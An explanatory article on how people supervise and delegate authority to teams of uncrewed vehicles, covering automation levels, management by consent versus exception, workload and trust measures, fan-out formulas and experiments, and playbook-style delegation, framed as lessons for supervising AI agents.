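# Delegating authority to uncrewed subordinates in manned-unmanned teams, and what it teaches about supervising fleets of AI agents

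## What it means to direct several uncrewed systems

In a manned-unmanned team, people, often in a crewed vehicle, work on a shared task with uncrewed aircraft, ground robots or boats that do part of the work alone. Formulas for how many uncrewed vehicles one person can handle date from the early 2000s. The US Air Force is now developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly and fight while directed from a crewed aircraft. Similar questions about workload, trust and authority have since come up in offices, where one person may supervise many AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, without instruction at each step.

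*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) describes an F-16 simulator in which a fighter pilot works with four drones (CCAs). The pilot flies the F-16 by hand and is connected to the drones through a tablet mounted in the cockpit. The mission is to suppress enemy air defences, and some of the suspected targets are decoys. Software combines the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score from 0 to 100% for each suspected target. A score above 80% counts as a recommendation to attack, which the pilot can follow or check against the individual drones' readings.

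### Steering, supervising and delegating

The pilot steers the F-16 continuously, and every movement of the stick changes its path. Nobody could steer five jets this way at once. The pilot instead directs the drones through supervisory control, which means setting goals and limits for an automated system, monitoring it, and intervening when needed.

The idea has roots in undersea work. By the 1970s divers were reaching their depth limits, and fully autonomous robots did not yet exist. Engineers at MIT described a program that let a remote arm take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the arm on the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and entered commands to grasp, turn half a circle and pull. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on and the arm turned it again. Once the nut came free, the program returned control to the operator. The operator now planned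 the turning and pulling instead of controlling each movement by hand. A text from the HFES, the American professional society for human factors research, lists planning, programming and monitoring as parts of supervising automation, and this example includes all three.

The arm had almost nothing to decide, though. A supervisor who delegates hands over choices as well as movements. The pilot might order the drones to search a valley and let their software decide which drone takes which part, and by what route. The order can be very short if it calls a play, a named and rehearsed task template. Delegation of this general kind has been used with real aircraft. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, describes a pilot who acted as an airborne "quarterback" and gave a single CCA high-level directives.

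Developers of these drones divide the software in a similar way. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* distinguishes flight autonomy, the safety-critical software that keeps the aircraft flying, from mission autonomy, which directs what the aircraft does. Flight autonomy relieves the pilot of steering, and mission autonomy makes the choices the pilot has delegated.

A drone's delegated authority is separate from its capability, which comes from its sensors, weapons and software. The authority covers whatever people permit the drone to decide alone, and they can widen or withdraw that permission without changing the machine. A drone may be able to find a radar and launch a missile at it, yet have no permission to launch. A more worrying case is that a supervisor may give a drone authority over something it does badly.

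In their introduction to a NATO research group's work on controlling several uncrewed vehicles, Draper and van Breda expected the vehicles to make some decisions independently of both the supervisor and the pre-set plan. The supervisor would then have to judge quickly whether each decision was appropriate and how it affected the rest of the mission. Making these judgments is a different skill from flying, and arguably closer to managing staff.

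### The ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a ten-level scale that became the standard way to describe how much a machine does without a person. The table paraphrases the 2000 version, which most later researchers use and which differs slightly from the original at the lower levels.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
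|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among them and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follows the suggestion or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a set time unless the person vetoes it | Can veto within that time |
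| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Can ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own program calls for a report | Learns only what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

The steps between levels are uneven. A supervisor who does nothing prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the supervisor's power over the action hardly changes, but their knowledge of it shrinks.

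A single number also hides a good deal. A drone that collects and interprets data by itself but never fires without an order has a lot of automation in one respect and little in another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by rating four functions separately:

- gathering information
- analysing it
- deciding what to do
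- acting on the decision

Each function can be automated to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The ten levels describe the decision stage best, and the model uses a looser scale from low to high for the other functions. In gathering, for example, a sensor that sweeps the sky on command has a little automation, while software that filters out most of what the sensor picks up has much more.

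Data gathering and analysis are both highly automated for the four drones. Their sensors collect data while the pilot attends to the F-16, and software merges several sensors' readings into one score. The decision is at level 4 because the computer suggests attacking or ignoring a target and the pilot chooses. Action is also highly automated, but it begins only after the pilot's order, so decision and action together amount to level 5.

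Now suppose a commander lets the drones attack any target with a score above 80% unless the pilot objects within ten seconds. This moves the decision to level 6. It changes only the drones' authority, not their sensors, software or weapons.

High automation at an early stage can leave a pilot at level 4 with only formal control over the decision. If the pilot has no time to open the individual readings, sees only the score and follows it every time, the analysis software has in effect made the decision. This is one reason to take seriously a premise of Parasuraman and colleagues' model, that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing part of it. They proposed that designers first ask how a given level affects the person's workload, situation awareness, alertness and skill, and then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would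 be. On that reasoning, high automation is easier to defend for gathering and analysing data than for high-risk decisions.

Another gap in the scale, which matters more as teams grow, is that it describes only one person and one automated function. Supervising four drones at level 5 is a very different job from supervising one.

### Consent, exception and the loop

Levels 5 and 6 correspond to two arrangements that recur throughout the research. Under management by consent, the subordinate (the uncrewed system or AI agent carrying out the task) proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless the supervisor stops it.

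Requiring the pilot's consent is probably the safe choice with one drone. With four, the requests may arrive together while the pilot is evading a missile, leaving three drones circling and burning fuel while they wait. A person who has approved forty sensible proposals in a row may also approve the next one without reading it, which makes the approval a formality.

Management by exception removes the queue, since the pilot needs to respond only when something looks wrong. But the pilot still has to notice the problem, understand it and press the button in time. If the veto window is ten seconds and the pilot needs fifteen to grasp the situation, the pilot can't use the veto. When a supervisor is distracted, too little gets done under management by consent, while every action goes ahead under management by exception. Which failure is worse depends on the action, since most people would accept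 a drone changing its search route without approval but not attacking a fishing boat. The same aircraft can therefore sensibly use exception for its route and consent for its weapon at the same time.

Many writers prefer to speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they don't all use these terms the same way. In debates about weapons, "in the loop" usually means that nothing happens until a person approves, and "on the loop" that a person watches and can intervene. These meanings match consent and exception. Cummings and Thornburg's *Paying Attention to the Man behind the Curtain*, whose example is the operation of plants in a smart electricity grid, uses "on the loop" for the move from constant, direct control to supervisory control in general. A person who must approve a drone's request to fire is therefore "in the loop" in the weapons debates but "on the loop" in Cummings and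 Thornburg's sense. "Consent" and "exception" are safer terms because they make clear what happens when the supervisor doesn't respond.

### Measuring workload

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental and physical capacity. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so they use several indirect measures.

The cheapest method is to ask. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which dates from the 1980s. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version each rating runs from 0 to 100. People also go through the 15 possible pairs of these items and pick, in each pair, the one that contributed more to their workload. An item's weight *w* is the number of times they picked it, from 0 to 5, and the overall score combines the weights with the ratings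 *r*:

workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

If a pilot picks mental demand all five times and rates it 80, that rating adds 400/15, or about 27 points, to the total. Many studies skip the weights and average the ratings. With either method, the pilot rates the whole mission from memory. Fifteen dull minutes with thirty seconds of panic in the middle may therefore produce a moderate score, even though the designer needs to know about the panic.

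A second task gives a more immediate measure of workload. For example, the experimenter may ask the pilot to press a button whenever a light comes on, but only when the main task allows. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task is using up the pilot's capacity, even while the flying still looks fine. The choice of second task matters because a spoken task may compete very little with a visual one. The second task can also disturb the performance the experimenter wants to observe.

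Some second tasks add workload rather than measure it. In Scielzo and Lin's simulator, some fishing boats turned hostile in certain missions, and the pilot had to fly around them. The researchers used the boats to add workload and measured how much people felt with the NASA-TLX after each mission.

Body sensors could provide a continuous reading without asking the operator questions. Researchers record heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats, pupil size, skin conductance or electrical activity in the brain. But fear and physical effort also raise heart rate. Recording can also fail. The metal shell of the F-16 simulator interfered with the wristbands' wireless link, and Scielzo and Lin lost so much data that only the heart signal remained usable.

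Brain measures have the strongest appeal, but Hamann (2026), in *Windows into the mind*, doubts that they are ready. Hamann identifies unsolved problems with validity (whether the signal reflects workload rather than something else) and reliability (whether the same conditions produce the same signal again). These problems matter for any plan to let software take over tasks when a sensor indicates that the pilot is overloaded, because a false reading would change who is in control. For now, a study that combines a questionnaire with performance data deserves more confidence than one that relies on a body signal alone.

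### Measuring situation awareness

A pilot can be comfortable and still lose track of events. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, the pilot with four drones might know that the third is low on fuel, understand that it can no longer reach its assigned target, and foresee a gap in the search ten minutes from now.

The most direct test of awareness is to freeze the simulation and blank the screens. The experimenter asks where each drone is, what it is doing and what it will do next, then compares the answers with the simulator's records. This gives objective scores, but it interrupts the task and can't be done in real flight. A less disruptive method is to ask the questions while the task continues and time the answers. Researchers can also ask people to rate their own awareness, which is easy, but pilots who missed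 a threat do not know that they missed it, so their ratings reflect confidence more than awareness.

### Trust calibration

The pilot cannot check everything, and so has to rely on the drones for some of it. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Scielzo and Lin use the term in nearly the same way for CCAs. In practice, calibrating trust means relying on a subordinate as much as its reliability on the task at hand justifies.

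Suppose the drones' software recognises radars almost perfectly but often mistakes fishing boats for warships. A pilot who trusts it equally on both tasks will trust it too little on radars, too much on warships, or both. Lee and See therefore argued that trust should be correct on average, distinguish between functions, and follow changes over time.

A pilot can rely on automation too much or too little. One who relies on it too much accepts a bad recommendation that a look at the individual sensors would have exposed. Researchers call this complacency when the pilot checks too little because the system has usually worked, and they have studied it in separate experiments. A pilot who relies on automation too little rechecks every sound recommendation and takes back tasks that the drones do well. This uses attention that the F-16 or another drone may need, so telling people to trust automation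 less does not solve the problem by itself.

Pilots' behaviour also does not always reflect how much they trust a recommendation. An overloaded pilot may follow one that he or she distrusts, because there is no time to check it. It therefore helps to record both what people report and whether they accept, check or reject the advice. Scielzo and Lin put a five-point trust scale on the cockpit tablet, which blinked after 45 seconds to prompt a new rating, and also recorded how often people followed the recommendations.

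### Each drone adds capacity and takes attention

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) concerns fighters in which software manoeuvres the pilot's own aircraft. Even with only that aircraft to supervise, the pilot has to split attention between monitoring the software for safety and doing everything else. Directing a team of four drones multiplies the amount of monitoring.

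Suppose, for illustration, that each drone needs a decision every two minutes and each decision takes the pilot 20 seconds. One drone then occupies a sixth of the pilot's time, four occupy two thirds, and six occupy all of it, leaving no time to fly the F-16. In practice the pilot could handle fewer, because requests bunch together and the pilot needs time to recall what each drone was doing. The number of subordinates that one person can direct effectively is called fan-out, and adding drones beyond it may make the whole team perform worse.

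The Air Force considers the problem unsolved. In *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, Trevithick (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, said on a conference panel in December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators. Cropsey compared the task ahead to designing a telephone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. For CCAs, software would have to turn data from a great many sensors into a largely intuitive decision for the person responsible for lethal force.

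A simpler display can cut the 20 seconds, and giving the drones wider authority can stretch the two minutes. Either change lets the pilot direct more drones, but the pilot then sees less of how each one reached its conclusion and has less information for deciding which to check.

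## How many vehicles one person can direct (2003 to 2010)

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* proposed a formula for fan-out. Its example was a robot that drives in whatever compass direction a person sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. The robot makes good progress just after a command, but the longer it goes without attention, the more likely it is to have stopped at an obstacle. Its average effectiveness therefore declines and eventually drops below the minimum the task requires. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot takes to drop below that minimum after a command, and interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor then spends bringing it back to acceptable performance.

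### The fan-out formula

Suppose a supervisor looks after several identical robots, one after another. Each robot occupies the supervisor for IT and then runs alone for NT, so it needs help once in every period of NT + IT. Fan-out (FO) is the number of robots that the supervisor can fit into that period:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

With a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes, fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. The supervisor helps robot 1 from minute 0 to minute 2, robot 2 from minute 2 to minute 4, and so on, finishing with robot 6 at minute 12. By then robot 1 has been alone for ten minutes and needs help again. At any moment five robots are running alone while the supervisor helps one, which is why the formula adds 1.

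Olsen and Goodrich derived the formula from the share of a person's time that one robot uses, IT/(NT + IT), which is a sixth in this example. Fan-out is 1 divided by that share. A car takes up nearly all of its driver's attention, so its fan-out is about 1. The formula is not specific to vehicles and could equally describe AI agents.

Doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes raises fan-out from 6 to 11, and so does halving the interaction time to one minute. In practice, changing one often changes the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes its orders in formal logic and then works alone for a long while, but writing the orders might take so long that the supervisor ends up worse off. A robot can also have a long neglect time just because it is slow. It takes longer to reach the next tree, so the supervisor can ignore it for longer, but it gets less done.

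### Races with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* (2004) on simulated robots searching a maze. They first measured neglect time by placing a robot at random, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. In actual use, people left the robots alone for much shorter periods. Videotapes showed people redirecting robots headed for a dead end well before they reached it. People also set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots to get round obstacles.

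Neglect time therefore depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) later split it into the time a robot can run unaided and the time a person thinks it can. In their experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. They say the robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit the more the person misjudges that ability.

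Olsen and Wood's own remedy was activity time (AT), which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their formula was FO = AT/IT. If the robot keeps working while the supervisor attends to it, AT equals NT + IT and the result is the same as before. If the robot stands still during the interaction, as a factory robot does during set-up, AT equals NT, and the example gives five working robots instead of six.

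To measure fan-out, Olsen and Wood gave people more robots than they could use and counted how many were active on average. Some of their first paid volunteers made little effort, so the researchers switched to races between groups of eight, with cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots and ten targets to find. People kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at obstacles, 2.9 when they could bounce off them, and 5.1 when they could plan a path around them. With the path-planning robots, the average rose to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. Fan-out therefore depends on the environment as well as the robot, and a figure quoted without the environment is incomplete.

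The races gave the formula only indirect support. Olsen and Wood could not time the thinking that makes up most of an interaction, so they calculated interaction time from the other two quantities. They then checked whether it stayed the same across robots with identical controls. It did in the first race, but not when the robots were so fast or so simple that people could barely keep one going. Olsen and Wood explained this by dividing interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling that robot's situation, solving its problem, and entering the command. The first two should take longer as the team grows, but the formula treats interaction time as fixed.

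### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

In the example, a supervisor with six robots is always busy. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four robots keep the supervisor busy for just under 70% of the time, and five push the figure above it.

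Cummings and Mitchell's main objection was that the formula leaves out waiting. They distinguished three kinds of wait time (WT):

- **Interaction (WTI):** the vehicle waits while the supervisor works out what to do and enters the commands.
- **Queue (WTQ):** it waits because the supervisor is busy with another vehicle.
- **Lost situation awareness (WTSA):** it waits because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help.

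Their corrected formula is:

FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1, where WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

The brackets around WTI mark it as a wait already included in interaction time, not as a multiplier, so only the other two kinds of wait add to the denominator. Suppose each robot in the example also waits one minute in the queue and two minutes before the supervisor notices its problem. Fan-out is then 10/(2 + 1 + 2) + 1 = 3, half the original figure.

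In their experiment, each participant supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft attacking enemy air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves. The participant changed the plans when threats or targets changed, and answered questions from a simulated superior officer as a second task. Twelve people took part, nine of them with some piloting experience. After up to two hours of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13.

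Each person used one of four versions of the software. One listed the schedule as a table of text, and another drew the same information as a timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. The fourth used management by exception, arming and firing the weapons itself unless the supervisor vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Lost situation awareness caused the most waiting, averaging 264 seconds, against 82 for interactions and 35 for the queue. It accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder sessions into the formula, predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The 36% drop came with management by exception. Automatic firing shortened the interactions, but people still failed to notice aircraft that needed a new plan.

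The version with suggestions did worse than expected, which suggests that help with planning can take more attention than it saves. People became absorbed in smoothing out busy periods the software predicted for later, and neglected aircraft that needed them at the time. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that this group was not effectively controlling even its four aircraft.

These percentages show the direction of the effect more convincingly than its size. Only three people used each version. Everyone had four aircraft, so the researchers calculated the fall in capacity rather than observing it by adding aircraft. They also recorded a loss of awareness whenever an aircraft needed help and the supervisor took no action, even though the supervisor may have been thinking about the problem.

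### What happened as teams grew

Crandall and Cummings varied the number of vehicles. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), they sorted the relevant measures into three classes. Interaction efficiency covers how quickly and how well a robot's performance improves while the supervisor attends to it. Neglect efficiency covers how the robot performs alone. Two robots may have the same neglect time even though one performs far better during that time. Attention allocation efficiency covers how well the supervisor divides time among the robots, including how often he or she picks the right one to help next.

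Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. Before a robot could pick up an object, its supervisor had to find a named US city on a map, which stood in for checking a sensor image. After eight minutes the maze "blew up" and destroyed any robot still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

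Teams collected more objects as they grew from two robots to six, but not beyond six. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two and lost more robots than the smaller teams, although the extra objects tended to be deeper in the maze. Crandall and Cummings put the most effective team size at four to six, but the best size depends on the value of a robot relative to an object. If robots are cheap, losing one to collect two more objects is worthwhile.

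As teams grew, interaction time hardly changed but neglect time rose steeply, partly because people with only two robots kept interfering with them, and partly because larger teams sent robots on longer trips. This is a problem for the fan-out formula, because it gives a larger maximum team size when a designer measures neglect time with eight robots than with two, even though the robots are the same.

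Crandall and Cummings compared four ways of predicting fan-out, and none consistently predicted the observed range. Predictions from NT/IT + 1 rose almost linearly with the size of the team tested. The version with wait times gave steadier predictions, but they were too low. One likely reason is that it counts some time twice. While robot 2 waits in the queue, the supervisor is spending that same time on robot 1, and the formula subtracts capacity for both.

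A larger study, *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, supported the plateau. Its 64 participants did much the same task, again with two to eight vehicles. Collections rose up to six vehicles and did not differ significantly between six and eight, while losses rose with team size. Some participants had software that suggested cities and was right about 70 to 75% of the time. Others had vehicles that chose their own destinations unless the supervisor overruled them within 15 seconds. Only participants who had both aids collected significantly more, and neither aid, alone or combined with the other, significantly changed the number of vehicles lost.

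Crandall and colleagues then replaced the single formula with a simulation. They used the recorded sessions to estimate four sets of probabilities: how a vehicle behaves during an interaction, how it behaves alone, how long the supervisor takes to choose the next vehicle, and which one the supervisor chooses. The simulation sampled from these thousands of times. It reproduced almost exactly the number of objects that people collected without the extra aids, and slightly overestimated losses in the larger teams. The simulation needs far more data than a formula based on two averages, but it can account for a supervisor's mistakes.

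### From two people per robot to a dozen vehicles per person

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo report that the ratio of people to robots in practice ranges from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots. The low end comes from search and rescue, where people steered robots through rubble by hand. In *Up from the Rubble*, Murphy and Burke (2005) drew on three disasters, including the World Trade Center attack, and nine field exercises. Two people working together were nine times more likely to find a victim than one person alone. Understanding what the robot had found was a bigger obstacle than navigating.

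Whetten and colleagues cite *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) for the high end. That review, whose own highest figure is 12, compares simulator studies by the largest number of vehicles one person controlled effectively. Software kept the vehicles stable in every case, so the studies differ in navigation and in mission management, which includes choosing targets and using sensors or weapons.

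| Task | Navigation | Mission | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, no aids | Manual | Manual | 1 |
| Small drones with autopilot | Consent | Manual | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | Manual | Consent | 2 |
| Several uncrewed aircraft | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Armed drones | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Armed drones against air defences | Consent | Choice of options, or consent | 5 |
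| Munitions that search for targets | Software alone | Consent or exception | 8 |
| Air traffic control | Exception | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Software alone | Consent | 12 |

The figures are four or five vehicles per operator when software gives some help with navigation and needs the operator's consent for mission decisions. They reach 8 to 12 only where software navigates alone or under management by exception. The highest figures also come from fairly unusual tasks. A cruise missile flies one way at high speed, with little time or fuel for anything except a change of target, and the aircraft in air traffic control have pilots on board. A drone wingman that must patrol, return and respond to surprises is more like the cases in the middle rows of the table.

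Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the automation levels afterwards and call them approximate. In most of the studies, "effectively" meant that expert observers found the performance acceptable. One model that accounted for fuel, missed targets and delays predicted that performance would be best with two to four armed drones and decline markedly beyond about five.

A maximum is also a poor target because it leaves the supervisor no spare time. Whetten and colleagues simulated a supervisor who could handle at most ten robots. The team performed best with half of that capacity in use, because the supervisor could help robots before their performance fell to the minimum acceptable level. The 50% figure depends on the model's settings, but the reason for keeping some time free applies more generally.

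### Where the averages break down

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list conditions under which the original formula would hold. Requests would have to come one at a time and get an immediate answer. The supervisor could never be idle while a vehicle needed help, and would always have to choose the right vehicle to attend to.

The experiments cast doubt on that last condition. In Crandall and Cummings's maze, a warning appeared beside the button of each robot that needed help, but people's choices still got worse as the team grew. A warning shows the supervisor that a robot has stopped, but not whether it matters more than other stopped robots.

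The formula also requires the vehicles to work independently. If one drone has to mark a target for another drone's missile, a delay to the first holds up both. Vehicles can get in each other's way even when they aren't working together. In Olsen and Wood's early trials, all the robots started in one corner, and crowding kept most of them from moving. Fan-out was low in those trials even though the supervisors had attention to spare.

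On paper, mixed teams are easier to account for because the shares of attention can be added together. A ground robot that needs three minutes in every six takes half of the supervisor's time. Three of the aircraft from the earlier example, at a sixth each, take the other half. But the sum leaves out the extra time a person needs to switch between different kinds of vehicle, and the order in which to serve them. In Nehme and Cummings's simulations, the effect of mixing vehicles depended heavily on how busy the mix kept the supervisor. In later trials with larger fleets, the number of vehicles was a weak predictor of workload.

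The assumption of steady demand is probably the most dangerous one. Nehme and Cummings describe the supervisor as the single server in a queue, like a shop with one till. Requests arrive at an average rate λ and the supervisor can deal with them at an average rate μ, so the supervisor is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time. In the simplest textbook version, with random arrivals and varying service times, the average wait in the queue is:

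wait = IT × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With an interaction time of two minutes, a vehicle waits an average of two minutes if the supervisor is busy 50% of the time, eight minutes at 80%, and 18 minutes at 90%. Waits are somewhat shorter in a small team, since a vehicle already in the queue sends no new requests. Still, they become long well before average demand exceeds what the supervisor can handle.

*Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* describes an algorithm that orders the supervisor's tasks, starting with those that return robots to autonomous work soonest. In simulation, it performed better than first come, first served. The maximum team size in those simulations was always at least as large as fan-out, which seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell. However, a simulated supervisor who follows a schedule presumably never overlooks a robot, and overlooked vehicles caused most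 of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

Even a good schedule cannot do much when several robots suddenly need help at once. Suppose jamming stops all six robots in the example simultaneously. The supervisor helps the first immediately, the second after two minutes and the sixth after ten. Each robot still needs an average of only two minutes of help in every twelve, so the formula still gives six robots. But the supervisor finishes with the last robot just as the first needs help again, which leaves no time for another unexpected problem. With four robots, the supervisor would finish after eight minutes and have four minutes free.

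A ten-minute wait may be safe for a robot parked in a corridor, but not for an aircraft flying towards a missile battery. If several vehicles fail at once and each can safely wait D minutes, the supervisor can rescue at most 1 + D/IT of them in time, rounded down, where IT is the interaction time in minutes. With a safe wait of three minutes and an interaction time of two, the supervisor can rescue two vehicles, compared with a fan-out of six.

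This limit does not depend on neglect time. More capable software lets each vehicle run longer between ordinary requests, which increases the team size given by the fan-out formula, but the supervisor gets no extra time when everything fails at once. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) therefore adapted fan-out into a model in which overload changes during a mission.

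One way to direct more vehicles is to give a single command to several of them. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that group commands are necessary for high performance with large teams. But the supervisor then sees less of what each vehicle is doing and has less control over it.

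## Delegating by named plays and stated limits (2005 to 2015)

A single order to six vehicles is useful only if software can turn it into a separate job for each of them. A quarterback does something similar by calling a play, which gives ten other players a goal and a range of acceptable moves. They work out the rest while the quarterback is busy with the ball. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, proposed directing uncrewed combat aircraft this way. By their account, each drone then flying over Afghanistan took four or five people to control. The programme behind their work, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed to have one person control five or more aircraft in a realistic simulation.

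Christopher Miller of Smart Information Flow Technologies and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman turned the sports comparison into a general principle that a supervisor should be able to delegate to a machine as flexibly as to a capable human assistant, sometimes giving only a goal and sometimes exact instructions. The supervisor chooses the level of automation for each task during the work, whereas with the ten-level scale a designer usually chooses it in advance.

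This works only if the person and the software divide up the work in the same way, so Miller's prototypes used a shared hierarchy of tasks. "Watch this bridge" might sit at the top, with launching a drone, flying it to the bridge, filming, and bringing it home below it. Flying to the bridge breaks down into legs between waypoints. The supervisor can give an order at any level and leave everything below it to the software. The software can also report a problem in the supervisor's terms, such as "no route to the bridge".

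### Five kinds of order

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, lists five delegation methods and attaches a duty to each. The table applies them to the bridge.

| Method | What the supervisor might order | What the subordinate owes in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Keep the bridge in view until dusk" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| Plan | "Fly up the river, circle the bridge at 500 metres and film it" | Follow the plan if possible, or report that it can't |
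| Limit | "Stay off the east bank" | Avoid the east bank if possible, and report if not |
| Stipulation | "Use the infrared camera" | Do so if possible, and report if not |
| Policy | "Staying hidden matters more than sharp pictures" | Make the choices that score best on these priorities |

A drone given a goal behaves differently from one given a plan when something unexpected happens. If fog covers the bridge, a drone with the goal of keeping the bridge in view has to fly lower, switch to another sensor or report failure. A drone with a plan can keep filming the fog, because it is required to follow the plan "regardless of outcome". A supervisor may still prefer the plan if other aircraft are nearby and predictable movement matters more than the pictures.

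Supervisors can combine the methods, and probably would in most real orders. "Watch the bridge until dusk, stay off the east bank and use the infrared camera" contains a goal, a limit and a stipulation. The drone has to respect the limit only if possible, even though the order sounds absolute. Miller uses a separate approval requirement for actions that must never happen without a person's agreement, such as firing a weapon.

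Policies suit orders that a commander gives long in advance, for situations nobody can list. In Miller's worked example, a commander shares out bandwidth on a battlefield communications network by giving each kind of request an importance value. A request for weather information might get 0.2, but 0.8 if it comes from a reconnaissance task, uses one particular satellite and goes to one particular division. The software reads the commander's statements in order and applies the first one that matches, so the narrow statement must come before the general one. Otherwise, every weather request would get 0.2. If a higher commander also has a policy, the software can combine the two values, for instance by averaging 0.5 and 0.7 to get 0.6.

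Miller's illustration ends with a catch-all statement that gives all remaining requests a value of 0.1. Every request therefore gets a value, but an urgent request of a kind the commander didn't anticipate goes to the back of the queue.

### From calling a play to flying it

Miller's group built the Playbook software on these ideas. Its early prototypes accepted plans and stipulations. One, developed with Honeywell Laboratories, let a person on the ground plan a mission for several uncrewed combat aircraft before take-off.

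The supervisor first chose one of three plays: interdiction, airfield denial or suppression of enemy air defences. The software's outline for airfield denial was to fly in, attack and fly out, with an optional attack on air defences. The software still needed a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, which the supervisor could mark on a map. The supervisor could also choose the aircraft or leave that to the planning software.

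The supervisor could then press "Finish Plan" and let the software fill in the rest. The supervisor could instead open the flying-in phase, choose between formation and dispersed flight, set altitude limits for take-off, and continue down to the simplest actions the aircraft could execute. The menus offered only options that were feasible at the time. In the extreme case, five selections produced a workable plan for several aircraft.

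The planning software also checked feasibility. If a target lay beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reported that it could not produce a plan. In the full design, an acceptable plan goes to a separate program that makes moment-to-moment adjustments during the mission and passes instructions to the ordinary flight controls.

Planning on the ground lets the supervisor do most of the work when they have attention to spare. Calling plays in flight is harder for both the supervisor and the software. A drone already circling does not need the take-off step, so the software has to work out which parts of a play no longer apply. It also has to keep checking whether headwinds, breakdowns or enemy action have made the plan unachievable. Miller described both as work still to do. The prototype also had no way to add a new top-level play, and the group had not yet run rigorous tests with people.

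### Authority for each part of a task

A play specifies what the subordinate should do, but not how much it may do without asking. Early versions of Playbook kept that permission roughly constant: the software made any plan it could within the supervisor's instructions and submitted it for approval before or during execution. In a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, proposed setting the permission separately. Each act of delegation would then specify a task, the resources for it, and a level of authority over both. The levels are:

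- **Full:** the subordinate decides and acts without reporting.
- **Inform:** it decides and acts, but has to report what it did.
- **Override:** it acts unless the supervisor steps in.
- **Approval:** it makes a plan and waits for the supervisor to approve it.
- **Recommend:** it suggests a plan, and the supervisor decides what to do and who does it.
- **Monitor:** it comments on a plan that the supervisor makes.
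- **None:** the supervisor keeps the task.

Override corresponds to management by exception, and approval to management by consent. Different parts of one play can have different levels of authority. In Miller's example of flying over a target, the drone needs approval to get airborne and has full authority over the flight to the target. It may only recommend how to take the photographs, and at the end of the mission it acts alone but reports what it did. Authority can also vary by resource, so software might use a company's own drone freely but have to ask before using the battalion's.

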